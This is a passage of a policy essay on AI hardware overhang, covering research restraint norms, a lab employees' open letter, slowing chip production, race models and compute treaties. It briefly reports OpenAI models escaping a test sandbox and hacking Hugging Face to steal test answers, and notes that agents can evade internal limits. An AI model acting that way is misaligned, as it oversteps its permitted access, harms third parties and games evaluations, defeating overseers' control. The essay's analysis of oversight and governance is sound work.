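The rules were harder to uphold once money was at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A team at the University of California, San Francisco broke the guidelines while racing to clone the gene for insulin. Yi sees little evidence that the rules controlled commercial work, whereas the National Library of Medicine calls them effective. Both could be right if the rules worked well among academics who depended on public grants but less well among people racing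 to make a product. AI developers have more in common with the people racing to make a product.

Norms among researchers may also form too slowly. The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments began about a year after the first experiments of 1973. That delay was tolerable because few laboratories had mastered the technique. In a hardware overhang, AI developers could scale up a new method long before anyone could organise a conference, so they would have to agree on the rules before the breakthrough.

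### A warning about something nobody can build yet

Biologists are now attempting this with mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms, like a left and a right hand, and known life mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Human immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that normally prey on bacteria might fail to stop it, so it could spread through people, crops and wild ecosystems.

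In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), which warned of the dangers and called for broad discussion of how to proceed. A 299-page technical report came out with the article. AAI (2025), a society of immunologists, reported that the authors asked funders not to support the research and scientists to pause it. Kate Adamala had previously worked towards making mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world* says that many other researchers on the same path also signed, so the norm began partly with people who were giving up their own line of research.

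The warning drew a wide response. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) lists an expert meeting held by the British government, an endorsement from Germany's biological safety commission, a briefing from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, and a joint statement by a Chinese arms control association and an American nonprofit. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found no research group known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the EU, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

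This is good evidence that scientists can agree on restraint before a danger exists. It is weaker evidence about whether the restraint will last, because experts think mirror life is still 10 to 30 years away, so nobody has yet had the chance to break the norm by building it. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) was still explaining the basic facts to officials so that policy discussions could start from a common understanding.

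Mirror life also has advantages that AI lacks. The field is small and has little funding, and its researchers can give up the organism and keep most of the medical benefits. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2026) concludes that mirror molecules are worth pursuing but that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits. Biologists also know what they are trying to avoid. Adamala says she could list the steps needed to build a mirror cell. Nobody could write such a list for AI during a software stall, because a researcher who knew the steps could end the stall.

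Even with a clear target, the norm may become harder to keep. Biologists are still making mirror molecules and trying to build ordinary cells from scratch, and the UN advisers warn that progress could make mirror life cheaper and accessible to more people. These advances accumulate much as chips do during a stall, so anyone willing to break the norm would have less left to do. Several of the scientists behind the warning write in Think Global Health that self-restraint is not enough and that governments must turn it into lasting policy.

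### What AI laboratories hold back

The restraint AI developers have practised has mostly applied to finished models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, but two computer science graduates had trained and released their own copy by August. OpenAI had published enough about the design for others to repeat the work, so the staged release delayed access to one model but did not stop the method from spreading.

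Laboratories still withhold models, now for more serious reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the more capable of the two, a research prototype.

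These decisions would do little about a breakthrough that ended a stall. A company can lock away the large files that make up a finished model, but a training method may fit in a few pages, and employees remember it when they change jobs. Leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret, but mainly to protect their lead, and a company that tells nobody about a method can still scale it up itself. Publication rules therefore don't establish the most important norm in an overhang, which is restraint in using a discovery.

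Researchers have asked for that restraint before. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories wanted to be the only one to stop, and they carried on. Yet *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to halt together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

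### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They warned that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let people control the pace of automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

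The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026), still a small share of the workforce. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and calculated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind had signed (cited in thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Senior researchers signed at higher rates than these averages. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

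The signatories agreed on less than the list suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Outside the companies, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording played down the chance that AI destroys civilisation.

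The July letter is better evidence of shared belief than of a working norm. No signatory promised to withhold a method, limit an experiment or report a colleague. The signatories asked for outside help because they did not expect voluntary restraint to survive competition. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to coordinate anyway, in a letter hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026). Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, notes that antitrust law is one obstacle, since rivals who agree to slow down may be breaking it.

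The letter followed months of rapid progress and came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. After five years with little AI progress and no such incident, far fewer people would probably sign such a letter, even though the hardware overhang would be larger. But any tools that result from the letter could outlast the alarm, and this may be the letter's main value against a late breakthrough.

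### Dissenters, secrecy and automated research

A norm can fail even if nearly everyone keeps it. Suppose that ten teams find a method independently and that each has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten do so is only about a third:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

In practice, research teams watch one another, which can help or hurt a norm. According to Time's *Doomsday*, a few physicists asked their colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing atomic data so that Germany could not use it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway, and the physicists in New York then published theirs.

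Norms could still help even if somebody eventually breaks them, because the team that first finds the method could use a few months' delay to test it on a small scale and warn others. A dissenter also needs hardware. If the method takes thousands of chips, the companies that own them can refuse to run it, and a treaty could put legal limits on the research itself. If it takes only a few, one dissenter may be enough to defeat the norm.

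Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding faults in a laboratory's methods and from telling whether the laboratory is being careful or quietly building a lead. The biologists of 1974 avoided these problems by publishing their warning and inviting journalists to Asilomar. They could be open because readers could not quickly carry out the dangerous experiments from a description. During a hardware overhang, readers might be able to put a published AI method to use that quickly.

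Researchers can deal with part of this problem by disclosing that a method brings a large gain without revealing how it works. A reporting duty could require a company to tell a government body, in confidence, when a new method cuts the compute needed for a given result by more than an agreed factor. The report would give the size of the gain and the company's plans for scaling up, but omit the details needed to copy the method. Outside evaluators working inside the laboratory could check the report. Existing reporting duties are not designed for this. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which do not include unexpectedly successful experiments.

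A company that wants to keep its lead may still say nothing, and its own staff are then the people most likely to know. In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI workers, most of them from OpenAI, warned in an open letter that companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns (The Verge, *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*). The workers pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many AI risks don't involve breaking the law. Scaling up a new method too fast would probably be legal, so staff would need protection for reporting serious dangers as well as crimes, and a secure channel to someone who can understand the report.

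Fear of consequences may already keep some researchers quiet. A saved copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatures (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Some of the anonymous signatories may simply value their privacy, but almost a quarter of all signatories preferred not to put their names to a request that their own employers went on to support.

All these measures rely on a person making the discovery. That is becoming less certain, because AI systems now supply research ideas and run experiments. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios. A developer might set thousands of AI agents to search for better training methods. One of them could find the missing idea and test it before any employee had read the results, and the risk of a damaged reputation or a lost grant would not deter it.

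The people who run the agents can still apply the norm to them by capping the compute an agent may use without approval, recording every experiment and setting an alarm for unusually large gains in efficiency. In some ways this is easier than supervising human researchers, who can try out an idea at home and leave no record. But agents can get around such limits, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, and a company's internal rules do not apply to someone who runs a freely downloadable model on rented chips.

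## Could hardware progress be slowed, and would that help?

Sandberg's list of protections ended with a more drastic measure, deliberately slowing Moore's law, because everyone who wants to scale up a new method needs chips, while a norm restrains only the people who accept it. If hardware improves more slowly during a software stall, a late breakthrough will have less spare compute to run on.

Governments could try to slow advances in chip technology, the growth of chip production or the construction of data centres. Better designs and manufacturing processes give buyers more computing power for the same money. More factories produce more chips each year. Data centres provide the buildings, power and cooling that the chips need to run.

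Moore's law concerns chip technology, which now accounts for the smaller part of the growth in compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that computing power per dollar rises about 1.3-fold a year. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the rest of the growth, a factor of about 1.9, comes from buyers spending more. Suppose that chip technology stopped improving altogether for five years and buyers kept raising their spending at the same rate:

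(2.5 ÷ 1.3)⁵ ≈ 26

If chips stopped improving, compute would still grow 26-fold, compared with 98-fold if they kept improving. A much smaller surplus would require limits on how many chips companies make or use.

### Is faster hardware harmful on balance?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom concludes that faster hardware progress is probably bad. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant pages, sets out his reasons. Faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control it. It also lets developers make up for weak ideas with more computing power, so they may succeed without understanding what they have built. Language models partly support this second point, since developers scaled them up long before anyone could explain much of what happens inside them.

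Bostrom also expects faster hardware progress to produce a larger overhang and so a faster takeoff, leaving people less time to respond and less chance to limit how much hardware an AI could access. Cheap computing power would help small projects compete, and he thinks small projects are less likely to be careful. This worry looks weaker now that frontier developers use chips worth billions of dollars, but it would return if a new method needed little compute. He sees one possible advantage in a fast takeoff, which is more likely to leave a single authority in control instead of many competing AIs.

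One objection to slowing hardware progress is that better hardware has brought benefits nobody foresaw. It made the internet possible, and with it much of the discussion of AI risk. Bostrom answers that computers are probably already good enough for such purposes. According to the reading guide, Kenzi Amodei replies that people in the 1800s or the 1960s could have thought the same about their machines. This is a good argument against freezing all computing, but a weaker one against limiting only AI chips, if governments can separate them from other hardware.

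Amodei's other objection comes from astronomy. We can detect about 10²² stars but have never seen signs of an alien civilisation, so some step between a lifeless star and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard to pass. If that step is still ahead of us, something probably destroys civilisations at about our stage. Hostile AI is an unlikely cause, because it would spread through space itself and we would see it. The danger would then be something that happens before advanced AI, so waiting longer for AI would be riskier than Bostrom assumes. But the hard step may just as well be behind us, for instance in the origin of life. One member of the reading group also pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and then not spread through space.

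Bostrom's verdict also depends on values, because it holds from what he calls the impersonal perspective, which gives weight to people who do not exist yet. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to want faster progress, because advanced technology might save them from dying of disease or old age. According to the reading guide, even this person should become more cautious once very long lives are within reach, since people would then lose far more in a catastrophe.

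His reasons are also in tension with Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 argument. They thought an early arrival of AI would be safer in one respect, because AI would have to grow on scarce hardware. Slowing hardware progress fits both views only if it shrinks the hardware surplus without merely postponing the breakthrough.

### How much smaller would the surplus be?

Suppose that governments cut the growth of compute from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year throughout a five-year stall:

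2.5⁵ ≈ 98

1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6

98 ÷ 7.6 ≈ 13

The policy would still let compute grow by half every year, but it would cut the hardware available at the time of the breakthrough to about a thirteenth of what it would otherwise have been.

If hardware progress were slowed, the installed stock would still grow from 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026 to about 114 million, instead of almost 1.5 billion. Even a complete halt in chip production would leave the original 15 million in place. Only a treaty under which governments tracked and sealed existing chips could shrink that stock quickly.

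Delay would also make the policy less effective. A stall is hard to recognise at first, because a few disappointing years look much like a temporary lull. If governments took two years to act, compute would grow 21-fold over the five years (2.5² × 1.5³), and the reduction would fall from thirteenfold to less than fivefold.

These sums assume that the breakthrough comes on the same date whatever happens to hardware. The model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of research compute, gives a different answer. If research compute slows along with everything else, researchers need more than eleven years to cover the ground they would have covered in five:

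5 × ln 2.5 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 11.3 years

During those 11.3 years compute grows 1.5-fold a year, or about 98-fold in total. The surplus at the end, and the jump that follows, are just as large as they would have been without the policy. The slowdown delays the jump by six years, which may be very valuable for safety research.

The effect of slowing hardware depends on what causes the stall. If researchers lack an idea that no experiment on current systems would suggest, slower hardware does not delay them, and the surplus shrinks by the full factor of 13. Sandberg worried about this case. If progress comes mainly from large experiments, the policy delays that progress.

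### How much compute do new methods take?

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pretraining innovations that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the main stage of training a language model. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computing operations in all the experiments reported in the original publication, where the publication gave enough detail. Barnett also estimated the total speed of the chips the researchers used.

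An experiment can take few operations but need very fast hardware, or the reverse. Testing one technique for spreading a training run over many chips took a negligible number of operations but required hardware as fast as about 480 H100s. The transformer's inventors, by contrast, used one machine with eight chips from 2016, and a single H100 could repeat all their experiments in a day or two.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a compute cap, a legal limit on either the total operations any one developer may use or the speed of the hardware it may own. Barnett tried a range of levels for each kind of cap. About half of the innovations would still have been possible with total operations capped at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with hardware capped at eight H100s. Both caps are extremely strict for laboratories that use tens of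 thousands of chips, and Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The figure of one half covers a decade of research, though, and new methods have been requiring more computation. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett's catalogue has eight innovations from 2024, and seven of them took more than 6 × 10²² operations, over a thousand times as many as the transformer. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations. A cap at that level might slow progress noticeably, even though developers used 10 to 100 times as much computation to train frontier models in 2025.

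The study may understate the compute needed, because researchers rarely publish their failures and often have to confirm later, using more compute, that a method works at large scale. The catalogue also leaves out methods that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save compute. Under a cap, they could run smaller tests, give up on poor ideas sooner and look for methods that suit scarce hardware.

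The transformer is the most informative entry in the catalogue for judging how a hardware slowdown would affect a late breakthrough. It changed the field more than any other entry, and it needed less compute to develop than most. If the next major idea is similar, a slowdown will probably not delay it much, and the hardware surplus will be smaller when it arrives. A cap on researchers' compute would do little to prevent the discovery, but it would stop them from scaling it up.

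### Could governments regulate chip-making?

Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, much of it written around 2012, considers only whether people could slow hardware progress and leaves open whether they should. Branwen was thinking of brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, which would take enormous computing power.

Moore's law had by then held for some sixty years, but Branwen argues that this is not evidence it would survive hostile regulation, because nobody had seriously tried to stop it. Governments had subsidised chip research, first to stay ahead of the Soviet Union and later to help their economies, and no major war had reached the countries that made the chips.

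Branwen bases his case on the economics of chip factories. A factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. By 2017, the next factory from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, was estimated to cost $20 billion. These figures imply a doubling roughly every five years. Few companies can afford this, so fewer could make each new generation of chips. The number fell from twenty for one older generation to five for the most advanced chips of 2012.

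If regulation pushed chip production into many small factories, Branwen argues, they would make fewer, slower and more expensive chips, as a regulator would want, because chip-making gets cheaper and better with volume. A competitive factory would also be hard to hide. Criminals can make methamphetamine in a bathroom, but a large chip factory uses tens of megawatts of power and can have 40 miles of pipes for purified water.

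Branwen's main precedent is nuclear weapons. In the 1940s people expected them to spread to many countries, but few countries have them, and the newcomers' bombs are crude by American or Russian standards. Branwen infers that governments can control the most advanced version of a technology more easily than its older versions. The comparison is encouraging, but businesses want new chips every year, and there is no such commercial demand for nuclear weapons. Older chips also matter in an overhang, because a large number of them may be enough to run an efficient new method.

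The computer scientist Anthony Berglas had earlier made a similar proposal, to ban the production of faster computers using controls like those on plutonium. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he later stopped believing that anyone could effectively restrict hardware.

#### The industry in 2026

Chip-making has become more concentrated since Branwen wrote. TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's contract chip-making revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4% (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). These shares include old and simple chips, but TSMC makes most of its money from advanced ones. In the third quarter, 79% of its wafer revenue came from chips of the "7-nanometre" generation or newer (박, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, 2026).

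TSMC depends in turn on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. In July, ASML planned to raise output of its most important machines by about 30% in each of the next two years (Hsiao, 2026, *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*). Demand will probably still exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and customers already want to place orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). By September, ASML had sold nothing in Europe all year (DCD, *ASML’s revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe*). All its machines were therefore leaving the continent, and a government can require a licence for each export.

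AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor. Three companies supply nearly all of it. According to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*, SK hynix earned half of the revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung a third and the American company Micron most of the rest.

The governments of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could therefore slow the production of AI chips. Limits on lithography machines would work slowly, because the machines already in factories keep running for many years. But the limits would also be hard to undo. A factory that lacks machines has to order them and wait, whereas one that is only capped on how many chips it may sell can raise its output as soon as the cap ends.

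The 2011 floods in Thailand offer some evidence on whether hardware catches up after an interruption. In October of that year, they struck a region with about a quarter of the world's capacity for making hard drives. Industry experts expected the market to recover within a year, but the backup company Backblaze, a large buyer, did not pay its pre-flood price per gigabyte again until September 2013. Branwen predicted prices for the following years on the assumption that progress would resume at its old pace without making up the lost ground, and even these predictions were too optimistic. The industry's consolidation into three companies and a shift by many buyers from computers with hard drives to tablets also contributed to the slow recovery. Still, there was no sign of catch-up growth. If governments limited hardware production, companies might not make up the lost production for some time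 after the limit ended.

### Brakes already at work

Nobody has yet tried to slow the world's compute for the sake of safety, but several things have held it back for other reasons.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Dutch government does not let ASML sell EUV machines there. The effect on China is large. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimated that one of the country's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

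Export controls have probably reduced the world total much less. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so other customers can buy what Nvidia does not sell to China. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. DeepSeek already runs much of the live traffic for one of its models on Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). SMIC's revenue rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, but 蘇 attributes the rise to chips for personal computers, supporting chips for AI servers and demand for memory, not to AI processors. Barnett thought export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already had enough hardware for most experiments. Chinese laboratories' open models are some months behind the best American ones, which is consistent with his view.

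A limit on chips in general would affect phone makers before AI developers, because AI developers can outbid them. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) reports that AI companies are buying so much high-bandwidth memory that other industries lack memory chips. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects shipments of phones and personal computers to fall by about 14% in 2026. A regulator would have to limit AI chips specifically, and even then factories might use the freed capacity to catch up on phone orders.

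Shortages can also lead to a later surplus. Howell warns of overcapacity, which has often followed booms in the memory industry because companies order new factories while prices are high. If AI stalled as those factories opened, memory would become cheap and plentiful, and whoever then made a breakthrough could expand at low cost.

Electricity limits how many chips companies can use. In its November 2026 projections, the International Energy Agency found that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment were holding back data centres (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support. The agency still expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030, and newer chips do more work per unit of power. Power shortages may also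 leave chips in storage. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in. Such chips would add to installed compute as soon as the power arrived.

Local opposition is the newest constraint on hardware growth. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, had voted to pause new applications, according to DCD. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. They would have the same complaints even if AI made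 no progress, which gives local opposition an advantage over constraints that depend on fear of a breakthrough. But a county can only refuse new buildings on its own land, so the developer keeps its chips and can look for another site.

### Costs and displacement

Computing power is an input to almost everything, so slowing its growth is expensive. Branwen compares a limit on it to a minimum price for processing power, which would fall hardest on cheap devices and poor countries. The memory shortage gives some idea of the effect on cheap devices. IDC forecasts that manufacturers will ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Slower economic growth would also mean more deaths from poverty. A limit confined to AI chips would spare most phone buyers, but it would still delay whatever AI might contribute to medicine and science.

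The cost is easier to accept if other countries share it. Imagine that the countries accepting a limit have ten times as much compute as China, and that theirs then grows 1.5-fold a year while China's grows 2.5-fold. China would draw level in about four and a half years:

ln 10 ÷ ln (2.5 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 4.5

China would struggle to grow that fast without EUV machines, so the real gap would probably close more slowly. Even so, a limit that covers only some countries could give the surplus to the countries outside it. Branwen doubted that China would join. Its government's authority depends heavily on economic growth, large chip companies would lobby against a limit, and officials tend to see international agreements as tools of a system that is biased against China. China might also argue that it has a right to develop as the West did. Branwen expected some of these attitudes to soften by 2040, but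 not enough to make an agreement likely.

The closer a limit is to chip production, the harder it is for companies to avoid it by moving elsewhere. A company refused permission to build a data center in Virginia can build one in another state or abroad within a few years, but if it cannot get chips from TSMC, it cannot buy comparable ones in any quantity elsewhere. Limiting production would therefore be most effective, but it would need the agreement of a few governments whose industries profit greatly from expansion.

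### Who would want to slow Moore's law?

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg asked who would want to slow hardware progress, and seemed to assume that nobody would. In 2026, many people want to slow some part of it. American officials want China to have fewer chips, residents want fewer data centres nearby, and some people want computing to use less energy.

*Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips* (Burns, 2024) proposes limiting chip technology itself, for environmental reasons, by capping how densely transistors are packed. Engineers have increased this density for decades, which concentrates heat and requires elaborate cooling. Burns would also have governments ask how much computing society needs. The proposal comes close to a direct answer to Sandberg, though Burns has no interest in a late breakthrough. Its weakness is that denser chips have also been more efficient. Computations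 per unit of energy doubled about every 1.6 years until 2009 and every 2.3 years since, largely because transistors were packed closer together. Burns hopes engineers who aimed directly at efficiency would find other ways to save energy. If they did not, data centres would need more power for the same work, and spending on additional chips would continue to drive most of the growth in compute.

Chipmakers may be less hostile to a limit on output than expected, because companies with strong bargaining power can profit from scarcity and a cap would protect them from new competitors. TSMC kept about half of its revenue as profit in the third quarter of 2026, and *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes a company increasingly open about its bargaining power. ASML plans to raise its prices even though TSMC, its largest customer, objects. Both companies are still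 expanding, so they apparently expect to earn more by selling more. The strongest opposition would come from their customers, who include the richest companies in the world, and from governments that see chips as a source of national power. Commercial interests can weaken even a limit aimed at a rival. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for a share of the revenue.

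This opposition would be weaker during a stall. If AI stopped improving and orders for chips fell, capping annual production at the level already reached would cost the industry little, because few companies would want to exceed it. The cap would not affect chips already installed, so it could not prevent the initial jump after a breakthrough. It would start to limit supply in the months that followed, when everyone with the new method tried to buy more chips.

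## Could rivals be kept from racing when a breakthrough comes?

Even with a cap on new chips, owners of existing chips could start racing as soon as a late breakthrough came. The first to scale it up would gain the most, so none of them would want to wait.

An overhang also lets more projects compete. If a new method needs a million H100s, the 15 million H100-equivalents installed by early 2026 are enough for 15 projects. If it needs only 10,000, they are enough for 1,500, and a start-up or a small country could rent its share. Fifteen owners might conceivably agree not to race, but with 1,500, governments would have to control the chips.

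### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how competition among several teams to build the first powerful AI affects safety. Each team has a capability c, set at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety effort s between 0 and 1. Safety effort slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e = 1, a team thinks losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

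With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each does best with a safety effort of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both teams know that the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety effort of only 0.3, the size of its lead, because if it took more care, the other team could cut its own safety and win. The risk is then 70%.

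When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety effort is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The average lead between two random teams is one third, so the average risk is 67%, compared with 50% when no team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is higher because close contests are common, and teams that know they are in one put almost no effort into safety. The average risk is also 67% when each team knows only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks.

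More teams raise the risk. With five, it is 80% without information and 83% with it. Less enmity helps a good deal. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, a team with a lead of 0.3 can double its safety effort to 0.6.

An overhang adds teams to the race and probably also lowers μ, because teams with the same method and plenty of chips differ little in capability. The team that skips the most safety work is then likely to win. With μ = 0.5, two teams without information choose a safety effort of only 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 75%. The model has a single race with no warnings, negotiations or partial failures, so the direction of these effects is more believable than the percentages, which are not forecasts.

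Shulman addressed the same problem earlier, in his 2009 conference paper *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*. States have a strong reason to race if the first to develop advanced AI might dominate the rest permanently. They also have a strong reason to agree on limits, since an AI that nobody controls would endanger every state, including the winner. To agree on limits, though, each state has to be able to check that the others are not racing.

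### An agreement to stop

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty meant to last until people can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

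The treaty sets limits on training by the total number of computing operations:

- above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run;
- below 10²², anyone may train freely.

The upper limit is roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI is estimated to have used for GPT-6 Astra. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty exempts safe, narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

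To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, though Scher and colleagues hope tamper-resistant devices on the chips can later replace some visits.

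The limits on chips and training work together reasonably well. At a third of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 11 days to perform 10²² operations and about three years to perform 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore complete a training run that requires approval, but would struggle to reach the prohibited level with current methods.

Better methods could make a small training run as dangerous as a large one is now, so the treaty would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to interview many of them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done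 forbidden research.

Under this last provision, a developer who found a new method late could not try it at medium scale in a monitored data centre without revealing it. Members would enforce the treaty through export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and could go further and disrupt a project that kept going. Scher and colleagues believed the design would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but said that advances in AI would weaken it. They also saw too little political will to adopt it.

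### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario built around "Plan A", a proposal that lets AI keep improving. The group recommends Plan A but does not predict it. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing chips and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. Inspectors in the factories would make sure new chips went only to licensed buyers. The project expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The missing 1.5% of the stock installed by early 2026 would be about 225,000 H100-equivalents.

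Companies would have to publish their training methods, though not their trained models, so that outsiders could see what everyone was doing. Both countries would limit how capable AI could become and raise that limit together. In the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts, they would pause and use these systems to work out how to control stronger ones. Monitoring would cost little compared with the data centres. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo, put the first equipment at a few billion dollars and say monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

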